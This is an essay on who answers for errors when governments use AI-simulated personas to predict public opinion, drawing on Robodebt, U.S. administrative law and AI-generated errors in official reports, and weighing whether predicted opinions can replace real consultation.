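Before Robodebt, officers averaged a person's income only as a last resort, after searching for other evidence of what they earned. Robodebt applied averaging to people who didn't respond, without that search. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

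Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, investigated the scheme and found that it complied with the law. The government conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato took it to court. BTW Media notes that the government agreed to the court's orders, so there was no contested trial on whether her debt was lawful.

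#### The Royal Commission

In 2022, Australia's new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which had the power to compel evidence. The commission heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of income averaging had been neither accurate nor lawful.

The commission criticised ministers, officials and advisers. It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking why his department no longer thought a change in the law was necessary. According to a passage of the report quoted in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the scheme with statistics he knew could not be right. The commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman, and that a department's chief lawyer had dishonestly held back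 advice that averaging was unlawful. The consultancy PwC had nearly finished a report on the scheme but never delivered it, and the department paid in full.

The commission referred six people, including Morrison, to Australia's new anti-corruption agency. The agency decided in 2024 not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reopened the matter.

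#### What a minister may take on trust

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reached a different view of Morrison, accepting his evidence that he had seen no relevant inconsistency in the departments' advice. Once a proposal reached the cabinet committee, ministers treated it as a guarantee from the departments that any problems had been settled. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and worked from summaries with "usually scant regard to the attachments".

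This reasoning would also help the director of transport. She could argue that she took the 62% figure as her department's assurance that somebody had checked it. But the agency was deciding whether Morrison had been dishonest, and it stressed that a minister must answer to Parliament for a department's mistakes even when not personally at fault. Similarly, the council could clear the director of deceit and still reject her plan or demand her resignation.

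If senior people may rely on summaries, it matters who writes them. The agency found that one official, Mark Withnell, had told colleagues in another department that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, had deleted the reference to averaging from the draft, and had added that the way of assessing income would not change. Investigators could reconstruct this from drafts, emails and testimony. They learned less about the missing PwC report. When they asked the firm for any instruction not to complete it, PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded one.

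#### Consequences up to 2026

The agency found that Withnell and another official, Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading colleagues while the proposal was being prepared and Wilson by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. It cleared the other four people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because criminal courts could not use key admissions from its investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports the Greens' complaint that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free".

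Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC). In 2024 the APSC found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not discipline those who had already left. In 2021, according to SBS, the Federal Court approved a settlement worth A$1.8 billion, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

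Taxpayers therefore paid most of the cost. The findings against the two officials came almost 11 years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme.

### How American courts review models

American judges mostly leave technical choices to government agencies, but they expect an agency to explain them. *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) is a leading case. The Environmental Protection Agency had limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations, after using a computer model to project how different limits would affect costs, fuel use and emissions. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule. It said an agency could use such models if it let the public comment on the data and assumptions, admitted uncertainties and kept final responsibility for the policy.

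Later rulings allow a court to reject a model that has no rational relationship to what it is meant to represent. That standard is easy to meet for a traffic or pollution model with known errors. It could be harder to meet for a simulated public if commenters pointed out that similar personas had differed from real opinion by 31 points and the agency had no better evidence about its own personas.

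Judges normally consider the reasons and evidence that the agency had at the time. If the agency had relied on the personas' 62% support, it couldn't wait for a lawsuit to test them. It therefore has a reason to keep the prompts, profiles and validation results from the beginning. A city's road charge would come under state and local law, which may be less demanding.

### Generative AI in official documents

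In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about a computer system that penalises jobseekers. An academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and refunded the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

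In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, partly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable denied to a parliamentary committee that AI was to blame, then wrote in January 2026 that the error had come from Microsoft's Copilot. Official inspectors criticised the force for looking for evidence that supported a ban. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in the chief constable, and he retired within days.

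The invented match was one of several errors in the police evidence, so his departure should not be attributed to AI alone. Both cases still show that someone can be held accountable for a false statement produced by a language model. The errors were also easy to prove because a reader can look up a judgment or a football result, whereas there is no original against which to check a persona's opinion.

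### Who gave an account, and what made it possible

| Case | Who gave an account | Forum | Consequence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast franchise | The transport department | Laidlaw's inquiry, auditors and Parliament | Cancelled award | Committee papers, emails and the model |
| Nitrogen permits | The province that issued them | Council of State | Order to repair the programme's reasoning | Published reports, which had gaps |
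| Robodebt | Ministers, officials and advisers | Royal Commission and anti-corruption agency | Compensation and two findings of serious corruption | Drafts, legal advice and testimony |
| *Sierra Club v. Costle* | Environmental Protection Agency | Federal appeals court | None, since the rule stood | The agency's rulemaking file |
| Deloitte report | Deloitte | The department that hired it | Partial refund | The report's own references |
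| Birmingham football ban | The chief constable | Parliamentary committee and police inspectorate | His retirement | The police report and his letter |

Outside firms rarely paid much in these cases, whatever share of responsibility theorists may assign to suppliers. Deloitte refunded part of a fee, while PwC kept its fee. Laidlaw cleared the rail department's advisers after examining what each had agreed to do and what warnings it had given. A city that wants its supplier to share the blame for a bad simulation would do well to write that into the contract.

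Individuals were more likely to answer for their conduct when the investigating body could compel evidence. Laidlaw had no such power and named no officials, whereas the Australian inquiries questioned people under oath and published findings about them by name. The Council of State blamed no one for the serious defects it found, but its ruling may have been more useful to the volunteers than a resignation, because they needed the calculations to protect a bog.

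Much of the evidence came from ordinary emails and drafts, kept out of habit or because the law required it, and very little came from records that officials had kept in order to be accountable. The invented city's simulation might leave less evidence. If the analyst asked for the 62% over the phone and the supplier later replaced its language model, it might be impossible to reconstruct or repeat the work.

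These cases can't show how often government models fail, because inquiries are held after disasters, not when models work. They also can't show how often a failure leads to an inquiry, because nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed. Naming an owner or publishing an assumption may not have prevented any of these failures. Robodebt, for example, had many senior people in charge, and some of them knew about the legal advice.

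The people who exposed these failures could check the official version against other evidence. Virgin knew what it had bid and what the department had told it about the loans. Benefit recipients knew when they had worked, and the volunteers could point to measurements of ammonia in the air. A resident of the invented city knows only her own opinion of the road charge, and perhaps her neighbours'. Even if the 62% is 20 points too high, she may assume she is in the minority.

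## Whether predicted opinions can replace expressed ones

Suppose the 62% figure is correct. The resident who opposes the charge is then in the minority, and the city learned this without asking her. If she complains, the director could reply that asking her would have changed nothing, because the simulation had already predicted her answer. Whether that is a good reply depends on what a consultation is for.

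### The case for prediction

The main argument for simulation begins with the faults of ordinary consultation:

1. Consultations hear from a small and unrepresentative part of the public.
2. Officials have to guess what everyone else wants.
3. A simulation that has passed tests on similar questions may predict this better than officials guess it.
4. So officials should use such a simulation rather than rely on their guesses.

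*Agent City Hall*, by Chance Jiajie Li at the MIT Media Lab, describes public engagement as sporadic and biased towards people with time, access or strong opinions. Few people would dispute this, but it is an equally good reason to poll a random sample of residents. Simulation is cheaper and faster than a poll, so the argument for it is strongest when a question is too small or too urgent for polling. For example, a health ministry facing a new virus may have three days to write its quarantine rules. In a few minutes, it could simulate a discussion between someone whose mother is abroad and someone with no room to isolate. It could then send a summary to community groups, who would at least have something specific to correct.

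Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, defend prediction on similar grounds. They argue that representatives often fail to represent what their constituents want, and that asking the public directly can be costly. They think officials can use AI to screen a policy for likely objections, to check their beliefs about whether people would accept it, and to justify a proposal. They regard the common worries about AI in policymaking as legitimate, but argue that these uses avoid or reduce them.

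Their most useful distinction is between prediction as an epistemic tool, meaning a way to find something out, and prediction as part of a procedure. The director uses the prediction as an epistemic tool if she reads the 62% and reconsiders her own assumptions. It becomes part of a procedure if the city requires majority support for a new charge and counts the personas' answers towards it. Justification is the hardest of the three uses to keep epistemic, because once the director tells the council that the public supports her plan, she is using the prediction in place of the public's own statement.

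Lim and Savulescu also distinguish predicted preferences from inferred values. An inference about values can go beyond anything a person has said. A model might infer from a resident's interview that she cares most about her son's asthma, and count her as a supporter of a charge she opposes. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a design choice between an AI system that acts as a delegate, mirroring the preferences people express, and one that acts as a trustee, judging what would serve their interests. Unless the supplier states which it built, a reader of the briefing can't tell whether 62% of residents would support the charge or would benefit from it.

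The third premise needs testing topic by topic. On the Korean policies, the models did worse than a constant guess of 50%. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) found weaknesses in how 18 models handled subgroups. A fair test would also record officials' guesses, since those could be even worse.

Better predictions of citizens' opinions may do little to change how legislators vote. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2026) found that when legislators' ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences, they voted with their ideology 72% of the time. A simulation might have helped if some of them had misjudged public opinion, but not if they knew what citizens wanted and ignored it. We can't tell which was the case from the 72% figure alone.

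A more ambitious argument is that simulations could ease the limits on how often governments can consult people. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño and colleagues, who trained models on Brazilians' policy choices, start from the trade-off between how often citizens take part and how many subjects they cover. They propose personal digital twins as assistants or intermediaries that would let each voter do more. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* makes a related case about ballot measures, where voters can usually only accept or reject a fixed text, so a popular idea can fail over its wording. The city could combine prices, hours, boundaries and exemptions for its road charge in hundreds of ways. No resident would fill in a survey on all of them, but her twin could, and she could then choose from a shortlist.

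The Brazilian twins were much simpler than this. According to *One Person, One Bot* (2025), they consisted of a short list of demographic facts and choices between pairs of proposals, and the idea has since shifted from representing a citizen towards simulating whole communities to inform policy.

Li wants to simulate how residents, developers and policymakers would argue. Each simulated agent has an explicit chain of reasoning that planners can inspect and update, and the agents debate until they find common ground. Li calls this a "consensus machine". A planner could use it to decide which compromise to try first. But a simulated developer's agreement to build cheaper flats wouldn't bind any real developer, so the real negotiation would still have to take place.

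### What citizens do for themselves

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) judge proposals of this kind by six things democracy is good for. They value three for their own sake: equality, because every citizen has the same right to contribute; authorisation, because citizens control those who exercise power for them; and participation, because taking part in public life is part of living well. The other three are practical. Conciliation helps people with opposed interests accept a result or find a compromise, transformation lets them change their views by dealing with one another, and collective intelligence draws on what many people know.

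They concede that an AI proxy that worked well might represent a voter's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they consider the experiment worth running. But they object that some of the value of democracy lies in citizens' own activity, such as arguing with an opponent or weighing a neighbour's interests. A proxy performs that activity in the citizen's place, so this value is lost even if the proxy always gives the answer the citizen would have given.

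A defender of simulation can reply that very little of this activity happens in a consultation on a road charge, since most residents never respond and ticking boxes on a council website does little to build civic virtue. That weakens the case against simulating people who wouldn't have taken part anyway. It doesn't justify closing the website, because Lazar and Manuali value the opportunity to take part, which residents have even when they don't use it.

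They also object that a system extrapolating from one survey treats people's preferences as fixed. Designers could solve this by going back to participants over several rounds. But a proxy can't give anyone the experience of seeing a question from an opponent's side and compromising as a result.

Group judgments may also become less accurate. The Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result, applies to questions with a right answer, such as whether the charge will shorten bus journeys. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 101 personas come from one model and all share its mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single persona. The actual gap would be smaller, because real residents aren't fully independent either. Many of them read the same news.

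The argument from conciliation is stronger against letting a simulation decide than against letting it inform a decision. People who lose a vote can see why they lost and ask for a recount, but they cannot inspect or repeat an AI system's procedure, so they have little reason to accept its decision. In the invented city, however, the elected council still votes on the charge. Drivers who lose that vote can accept it as a vote, unless councillors treated the 62% as settling the matter.

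Lazar and Manuali are more willing to let AI summarise real consultation responses, provided the summaries become good enough, because this could make it easier to take part.

### Subjects and participants

Luo and colleagues set preconditions for simulating people, two of which concern the people being simulated. The first is not to treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical outputs. They argue that better data wouldn't make these simulations neutral, because the data record how institutions treated people in the past. Suppose a poor district rarely writes to the council because the council ignored its earlier letters. A simulation may correctly predict that the district will hardly react to a charging boundary down its main street, and the briefing may present this as a lack of concern. Later models may then use that finding as their baseline.

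Luo and his co-authors would let such a simulation play a significant role in policy only under strict conditions. Its makers would have to check it against what the community itself reports, calibrate it with data that the community helped to produce, and state which differences within the group it can't capture. Otherwise the city should leave the group out of the simulation and say so prominently in the policy record. But if the department tests a plan on everyone except the poorest residents, the plan may not suit them. The note in the record helps only if it leads someone to talk to them.

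The second precondition is that people participate in any simulation of them. Luo and colleagues distinguish subjects, whom others observe and model, from participants, who help to decide what the process is about. Before anyone builds the model, night-shift workers should help to choose its scenarios, its assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes it measures. Showing them only the finished results would not be enough. Later they should compare the model's output with their own experience, because a worker might see at once that it assumes a 5 a.m. bus that doesn't run. They should also get the results in plain language, with a formal opportunity to contest them.

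A city that did all this would already have consulted its night-shift workers, so it might no longer need the personas. The effort makes more sense for a model that the city will use for years than for a single briefing. Luo and colleagues also count any difference between the model and the community's reports as a failure of the model. That seems right for opinions, which people know best themselves, but less so for behaviour, because residents who say they would switch to the bus may well keep driving.

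Simulations may also limit participation by making political questions look technical. Anyone at a council meeting can argue that it is unfair to charge a cleaner who starts work at five. To dispute a simulated majority, they would need to know about prompts and sampling, which many councillors and officials don't understand either. People who can't question the model have to defer to those who can, so the model replaces their judgment instead of informing it. Polls and traffic models can have the same effect, and nobody proposes to ban them, but councillors have had decades to learn the limits of polls.

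A simpler objection is that no one asked citizens for their views. In a commentary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies write that if citizens learned a model had predicted what they would probably say, many would reasonably ask whether anyone had really heard them. A person may support a policy but worry about how officials will carry it out, and people often voice such doubts only when asked a follow-up question.

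This objection works only if residents actually lose something even when the prediction is correct. If it were only about their feelings, a city could deal with it by not telling them about the simulation or by persuading them not to mind.

### A perfectly accurate simulation

If a simulation always gave the answer each resident would have given, complaints about bias against poorer residents, exaggerated differences between groups and missing night-shift workers would no longer apply. The worry about collective intelligence wouldn't apply either, since perfect copies would be as varied as the originals. If the simulation also reproduced everything residents would have written, it would include the letter about the dialysis clinic.

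Whoever commissioned the simulation would still have to decide which answer it should predict. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) emphasises that people's preferences depend on the context of the decision, and that attempts to measure them are seldom objective. A resident might oppose the charge when a pollster rings during dinner, and favour it after an evening's discussion with her neighbours. The simulation could predict both answers perfectly, so its accuracy would not settle which one to use.

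Medical ethicists have debated a similar case. A patient preference predictor uses data to infer which treatment a patient who can no longer decide would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend versions tailored to the individual patient. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that even a highly accurate prediction would differ from instructions the patient had written in advance, because writing them is an act of self-determination that authorises others to act for her. Both works concern patients who can't answer. A doctor whose patient can decide has to ask her, however good the predictor is, and most residents of a city can also answer for themselves.

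The comparison has limits, because a patient can refuse treatment, whereas a resident is entitled to a say but not a veto, and has to pay a lawful charge even if she opposed it. The objection about consent is therefore weaker here, but it still applies. A resident can decline to answer a poll, but she may be unable to opt out of having her answer predicted. Even with perfect predictions, a city could say only that 62% of residents would have agreed to the charge, not that they had agreed.

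The chance to change one's mind matters just as much when the simulation is perfect. Suppose 42% of residents favour the charge now, and the simulation correctly predicts that 55% would favour it after a month of public debate. If the city introduces the charge without the debate, it will have a policy that most residents would have come to support, but 58% will still not support it, including some who would have changed their minds if they had heard the arguments.

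The concern about residents' power to object applies just as much if the simulation is perfectly accurate. A resident who objects decides when to do it and whom to tell. She can go to a newspaper, join a campaign or take the city to court. If the department predicts her objection, it can act on it, ignore it or prepare a rebuttal before she has heard of the plan. A more accurate simulation gives the department a greater advantage.

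A city can answer residents' objections to some extent without consulting them. It could publish a reply to every predicted objection, and a resident might find hers answered better than in most consultation reports. But if the reply missed her point, she would need a way to tell the city, and the city would then be consulting her.

An opinion poll would fail some of these tests too. It leaves out nearly everyone, and the people who answer it seldom get a reply. A perfectly accurate simulation could replace polls, because a poll is meant only to supply information. But hardly anyone would let a city cancel its elections because a model had predicted every ballot. Residents would suffer the same kind of loss if a prediction replaced a consultation, though a smaller one, because a consultation settles less than an election does.

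### Conditional uses

Some researchers want to use information from simulations without letting simulations replace people. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers detailed rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups. A party should first ask what the group is for. If it wants to see how people make sense of an issue by talking to one another, it needs real people, whatever the stakes. It may use a simulation to compare messages or options, depending on how much a wrong result would matter and how closely the personas are based on data about real voters.

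Personas that a model generates from only a short prompt are acceptable only for low-stakes internal work. At the highest stakes, governments can use even a simulation with good data only to find ideas to test, not as authority to act. Novelli, interviewed in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), gave entering an alliance as an example of a decision too risky to base on simulated voters.

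Sorting uses by purpose also works for governments. The transport department could use personas to compare ten leaflets. It would have to bring together some shop workers from the edge of the zone to learn how they talk about fairness. Deciding whether to introduce a charge would count as high-stakes.

The assessment of risk needs more adjustment. A party that misreads its voters mostly harms itself, and they can choose another party, whereas residents have only one transport department and the city can fine them if they don't pay. Lazar and Manuali think equality and authorisation matter much more when the state uses its coercive power than in, say, setting rules for chatbots. A version for governments would also have to include the question of whether anyone has a right to be heard. If someone does, even a simulation with no risk of error wouldn't be enough.

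Novelli and colleagues also warn of "results shopping", in which somebody commissions simulations until one produces the preferred result. Suppose each run, with a different model or wording, has a one-in-four chance of showing a majority for an unpopular charge. The chance that at least one of five independent runs does so is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76.

Five simulations would cost very little compared with five polls, so it matters who can commission simulations and who gets to see the results left out of the briefing.

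Simulation can also help organisers prepare a real discussion. Novelli and colleagues trace this approach to *A replica for our democracies?*, an earlier proposal for digital twins in deliberative democracy. An organiser can run the same simulated meeting many times and change one thing, such as the moderator's style or the mix of participants. The city could test a rule of equal speaking time this way, then see whether it stops confident drivers from dominating a meeting of real residents. New moderators could also practise on personas.

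*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) proposes digital twins of political parties instead of citizens, because of concerns about privacy, manipulation and people losing their political skills. An AI agent would draw on organised records of a party's past decisions and statements, so a resident could check, for example, what each party had said about road charges over the years. The researchers suspect that their agents capture left-wing arguments more accurately than socially conservative ones, which would be a serious fault in a tool for holding parties to account.

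### How a supplement becomes a substitute

A simulation could displace real consultation without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a transport department holds ten focus groups a year and buys a tool like Singapore's Echo. In the first year, officers use it to prepare for all ten. In the second, they skip the group on a parking leaflet because the simulation produced no objections to it. The next budget pays for nine groups, and officers decide they can do without two more. After five years, there may be three left, even though each omission was sensible on its own.

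Pereira and Xing expect organisations to feel this temptation once they learn that AI can simulate public responses. Novelli and colleagues add that routine reliance may erode the skills that good judgment depends on. An officer who has never run a focus group will find it hard to notice when a persona's answer sounds wrong. If the personas draw on transcripts of real groups, as Echo's do, running fewer groups also means relying on older transcripts. The personas could then become less accurate, and the department would have less to check them against.

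Simulated opinions may also influence real ones. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas that she worries about leaders who learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect that back to the public. If the mayor keeps repeating that most residents favour the charge, some opponents may keep quiet or change their minds. A later poll would then seem to confirm the simulation.

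So far, these are arguments about incentives rather than findings. Pereira and Xing describe a temptation but no agency that gave in to it, and Echo's makers don't mean it to replace focus groups. Pereira and Xing do cite a related mistake in journalism. In March 2026 the American media company Axios reported "findings" by the AI start-up Aaru about trust in doctors and nurses, but these turned out to be simulated. The case shows how easily people can mistake a simulation for a survey, but it doesn't show that the simulation replaced a real survey.

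Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A government could publish how many focus groups, hearings and surveys it held each year before and after it began using simulations. Without such a count, few people would notice if it held fewer of them.

### Plans designed to avoid resistance

An accurate simulation can also be used to cause harm. Luo and colleagues give the example of a model of how immigrants behave. One government could use it to design better support with housing and jobs, and another to find the most effective deportation strategy. For the road charge, a milder misuse would be to choose the plan that people are least likely to fight.

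Suppose the department can draw the boundary in two ways. The first would burden 10,000 people in a poor district, and the simulation predicts that 5% of them would object. The second would burden 4,000 people in a richer district, and the simulation predicts that 30% would object. A department that wants to minimise resistance will choose the first boundary, because it expects 500 objections instead of 1,200, even though this burdens two and a half times as many people. This can happen even if the simulation is accurate, because the number of people who object is a poor guide to who would be harmed.

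There is nothing wrong with changing a plan because people would dislike it. If the simulation predicts that shift workers will object to paying at 5 a.m., and the city exempts the early hours, it has dealt with the reason for their objection. If the city holds the consultation in a month when shift workers are least likely to reply, it has only avoided hearing the objection. One test is whether the city would be willing to print its reason in the consultation document, which it could easily do for the exemption but not for the timing.

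Politicians used polls and local knowledge to choose convenient boundaries and dates long before they had AI personas. Residents' groups can afford simulations too, and could use one to find the argument most likely to persuade the council. That would make the contest a little more even, provided the groups heard about the plan while the council could still change it.

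## Who answers for what: supplier, analyst, official and minister

When a department uses an accurate simulation to pick the district least likely to complain, someone has made a choice that the council can question. Responsibility is harder to assign when the simulation was wrong. Suppose that three months after the director of transport signs the plan, a newspaper polls a random sample of residents, using the supplier's wording, and finds that 42% favour the charge. The city has already signed a contract for cameras. The supplier may truthfully say that it delivered what the department ordered, and the analyst that 62% of the personas were in favour. The director may truthfully say that she relied on her staff, and the council leader that he relied on the director.

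### Many hands

So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) rejects blaming only individuals, because that may punish people who couldn't have prevented the outcome, and blaming only the organisation, because that makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all.

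Under Thompson's test, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

A common excuse in large organisations is that somebody else would have done the same thing. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one person, it also works for each possible replacement, so nobody would be responsible. The excuse also fails when two mistakes overlap. Suppose the supplier warned that it had never compared its personas with real residents, but the analyst left the warning out of the briefing's annex, and the director never reads annexes. The analyst and the director could each say that their own lapse made no difference. Thompson would count both lapses as causes, because either one alone would have kept the warning from the director.

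He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. "The city adopted an unpopular charge" has too many causes to sort out, but its parts are easier to trace:

- The figure was 20 points too high because the supplier took one answer from each persona, and nearly everyone in an area gave the same one.
- Nobody learned whether a lower price would have been more popular, because the manager who commissioned the work tested only one.
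- The briefing said "62% support" because the analyst shortened a longer description.
- The plan went ahead without residents' views because the director signed it first.

Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They distinguish it from a responsibility void, in which people's combined actions produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. If somebody recorded the choices, most of this case is fragmented responsibility, though it may look like a void to a resident who has heard four people blame one another. The director signed too early, and that would be true even if the 62% had been right.

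### Cause, explanation and consequence

After a failure, people often confuse who caused the error with who must explain it and who bears the consequence. In the invented city, the supplier's method caused most of the 20-point error. The council will ask the director to explain it, because she signed the plan. If the city cancels the cameras, taxpayers will pay.

When people confuse who caused an error with who must explain it, councillors may assume that the director caused it because she is explaining it. Or the director may feel that she has nothing to explain because the supplier caused it.

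Some inquiries deliberately avoid the question of individual fault. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 announced that it would not blame individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons for this but thinks it made the commission's analysis less useful to later decision-makers.

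### What software does to each stage of account-giving

Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires information, an explanation and the possibility of consequences. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) examines how algorithms affect each of these. Most of its examples are scores for individuals, such as defendants, but much of the analysis also applies to simulated publics.

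Little information is available when companies keep their methods secret, and even a published model may have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. The council could obtain all 2,000 profiles and prompts and still not understand why the model generated "no" answers for the suburban personas.

An explanation has to include reasons as well as data. Engineers sometimes build a simpler model to explain a complicated one, but Busuioc warns that the simpler model only approximates the original and may rely on different variables. Asking a persona for its reasons has a similar weakness, because it will produce a plausible paragraph about bus fares that isn't evidence of how the language model arrived at its first answer. Designers also make value choices that officials may not notice, such as whether the personas for the road charge should represent all adults or only those who would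 pay.

Someone has to identify a failure before anyone can face consequences for it. A person who is refused a loan at least knows about the refusal, but nobody tells a resident when a simulated persona has misrepresented her.

Busuioc argues that none of this excuses officials. Managers who adopt a tool must make sure that somebody independent vets it, that staff understand it, and that officials can still give reasons for what they do. The person who makes the decision must know roughly how the tool works and how it might fail, a standard that leaves the director with a lot to explain.

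### The person nearest the system

People can also be blamed for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in safety features. The press nevertheless quickly focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish regards this as more than ordinary scapegoating, because the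 system's design had made one person formally responsible for taking over at the last second, a task that people do badly.

In the invented city, the analyst is the most likely crumple zone. He wrote the misleading words, but he had only one page and no say over the contract. The director fits the description less well because she had months to think and could have ordered a survey or refused to sign. She would fit it better if she had received the figure the day before a legal deadline, with no budget for a poll.

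Not every failure has this effect. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer received most of the blame. The operators could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, inquiries had traced them to the software. A faulty simulation may also come to light slowly, which could protect the analyst from hasty blame.

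### Must the decision-maker always answer?

A simple rule would make whoever signs the plan answerable for all of it. Residents would know whom to ask, and officials couldn't blame the software. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) similarly propose that a specific person be answerable for each decision to which a language model contributed. They add that this is possible only if officials control how they use the model and have checked its output.

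If the director resigns and the matter ends there, the rule does not stop the supplier from selling the same personas to the next city, or the manager from testing only one price again. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that assigning responsibility by rank and spreading it over everyone both distort the idea of responsibility. Luo and colleagues suspect that simulations may appeal to politicians partly because they divide responsibility among several parties.

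The rule correctly requires the director to explain the decision. The council should always be able to question her, and "ask the supplier" is not an acceptable reply. But the rule doesn't establish who caused the error or who should pay for it. The director can give a full account of her own decision and also show that the supplier broke a promise to test its personas. If that promise was in the contract, the city could then try to recover its money.

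After a failure, Thompson would also have the city name overseers to monitor how the organisation works and correct its faults, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the same thing happens again. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know a department best usually depend on it. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more. The city could make one official outside the transport department responsible for how every department commissions simulations.

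### A traceable chain of choices

The third precondition that Luo and colleagues set for simulations in policy is that nobody should run one without accountability. It has three requirements:

- The official record must attribute every consequential choice to an identified party.
- Whoever commissions a simulation must not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result.
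- People affected must have a defined way to contest the simulation and the use officials make of it.

Independent validation would have helped the invented city most. If the city's auditor had paid for a survey of 400 residents, the error would have been clear before the director signed. The requirement for independent validation goes further than the Aqua Book, which separates the person checking the work from the analyst who did it but leaves the commissioner more influence over the checks.

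The right to contest is the least developed part, because Luo and his co-authors don't name a body that would hear complaints. The city could let residents ask the auditor to examine a simulation before the council votes, and require a published reply.

They also call on developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports" that describe who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it, why that validation was enough, and who should interpret the results. Developers would add to the report as new clients used the simulation, and would include what went wrong. Suppliers have the least reason to publish that history, but it could be the most valuable part for the director, who might learn that the same personas had been off by 20 points in another city.

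Evidence from a similar scheme suggests that voluntary reports will often lack detail. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI suppliers to complete a fact sheet with 23 open questions. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed sheets. Of these, 22 contained little or no relevant information about training data, and 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance. One supplier reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

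Interviews suggested that suppliers did not say more because they saw the sheets partly as advertising and were wary of legal risk and competition. Kuehnert and colleagues still find the sheets useful for starting a conversation, because an official can tell from a vague answer what to ask next. The city could also use a supplier's report this way, and withhold part of the fee until someone independent has tested the personas.

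### Decision receipts

A supplier's report can describe a simulation without showing what an official did with it. *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins* (Srivastava and Bunge, 2026) proposes that every consequential decision leave a "decision receipt" recording what an institution decided, who authorised it and why, with links to the evidence. Officials would write the receipt while making the decision and never alter it, but they would add dated corrections.

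The receipt would record separately what the institution knew, what reached the official and what anyone could reasonably have checked. For the road charge, it might show that the director knew nobody had compared the personas with residents, but thought a survey would take too long. After the newspaper's poll, the council could judge her reason instead of guessing at it. It might well decide the reason was poor, because a survey takes weeks and the city will have the cameras for years.

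Srivastava and Bunge distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. A carefully documented decision can still be a bad one, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that the official was careless. They also say officials should decide whether evidence is good enough for a particular use. Their example is a flood model that can help a city choose which drains to clean first but isn't reliable enough to base an evacuation on.

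Their proposal is a short essay and has not been trialled. Officials might fill the receipts with caveats to protect themselves, but a receipt would have to be short enough for a councillor to read. Paperwork also takes time and effort. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of an American air-quality standard, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

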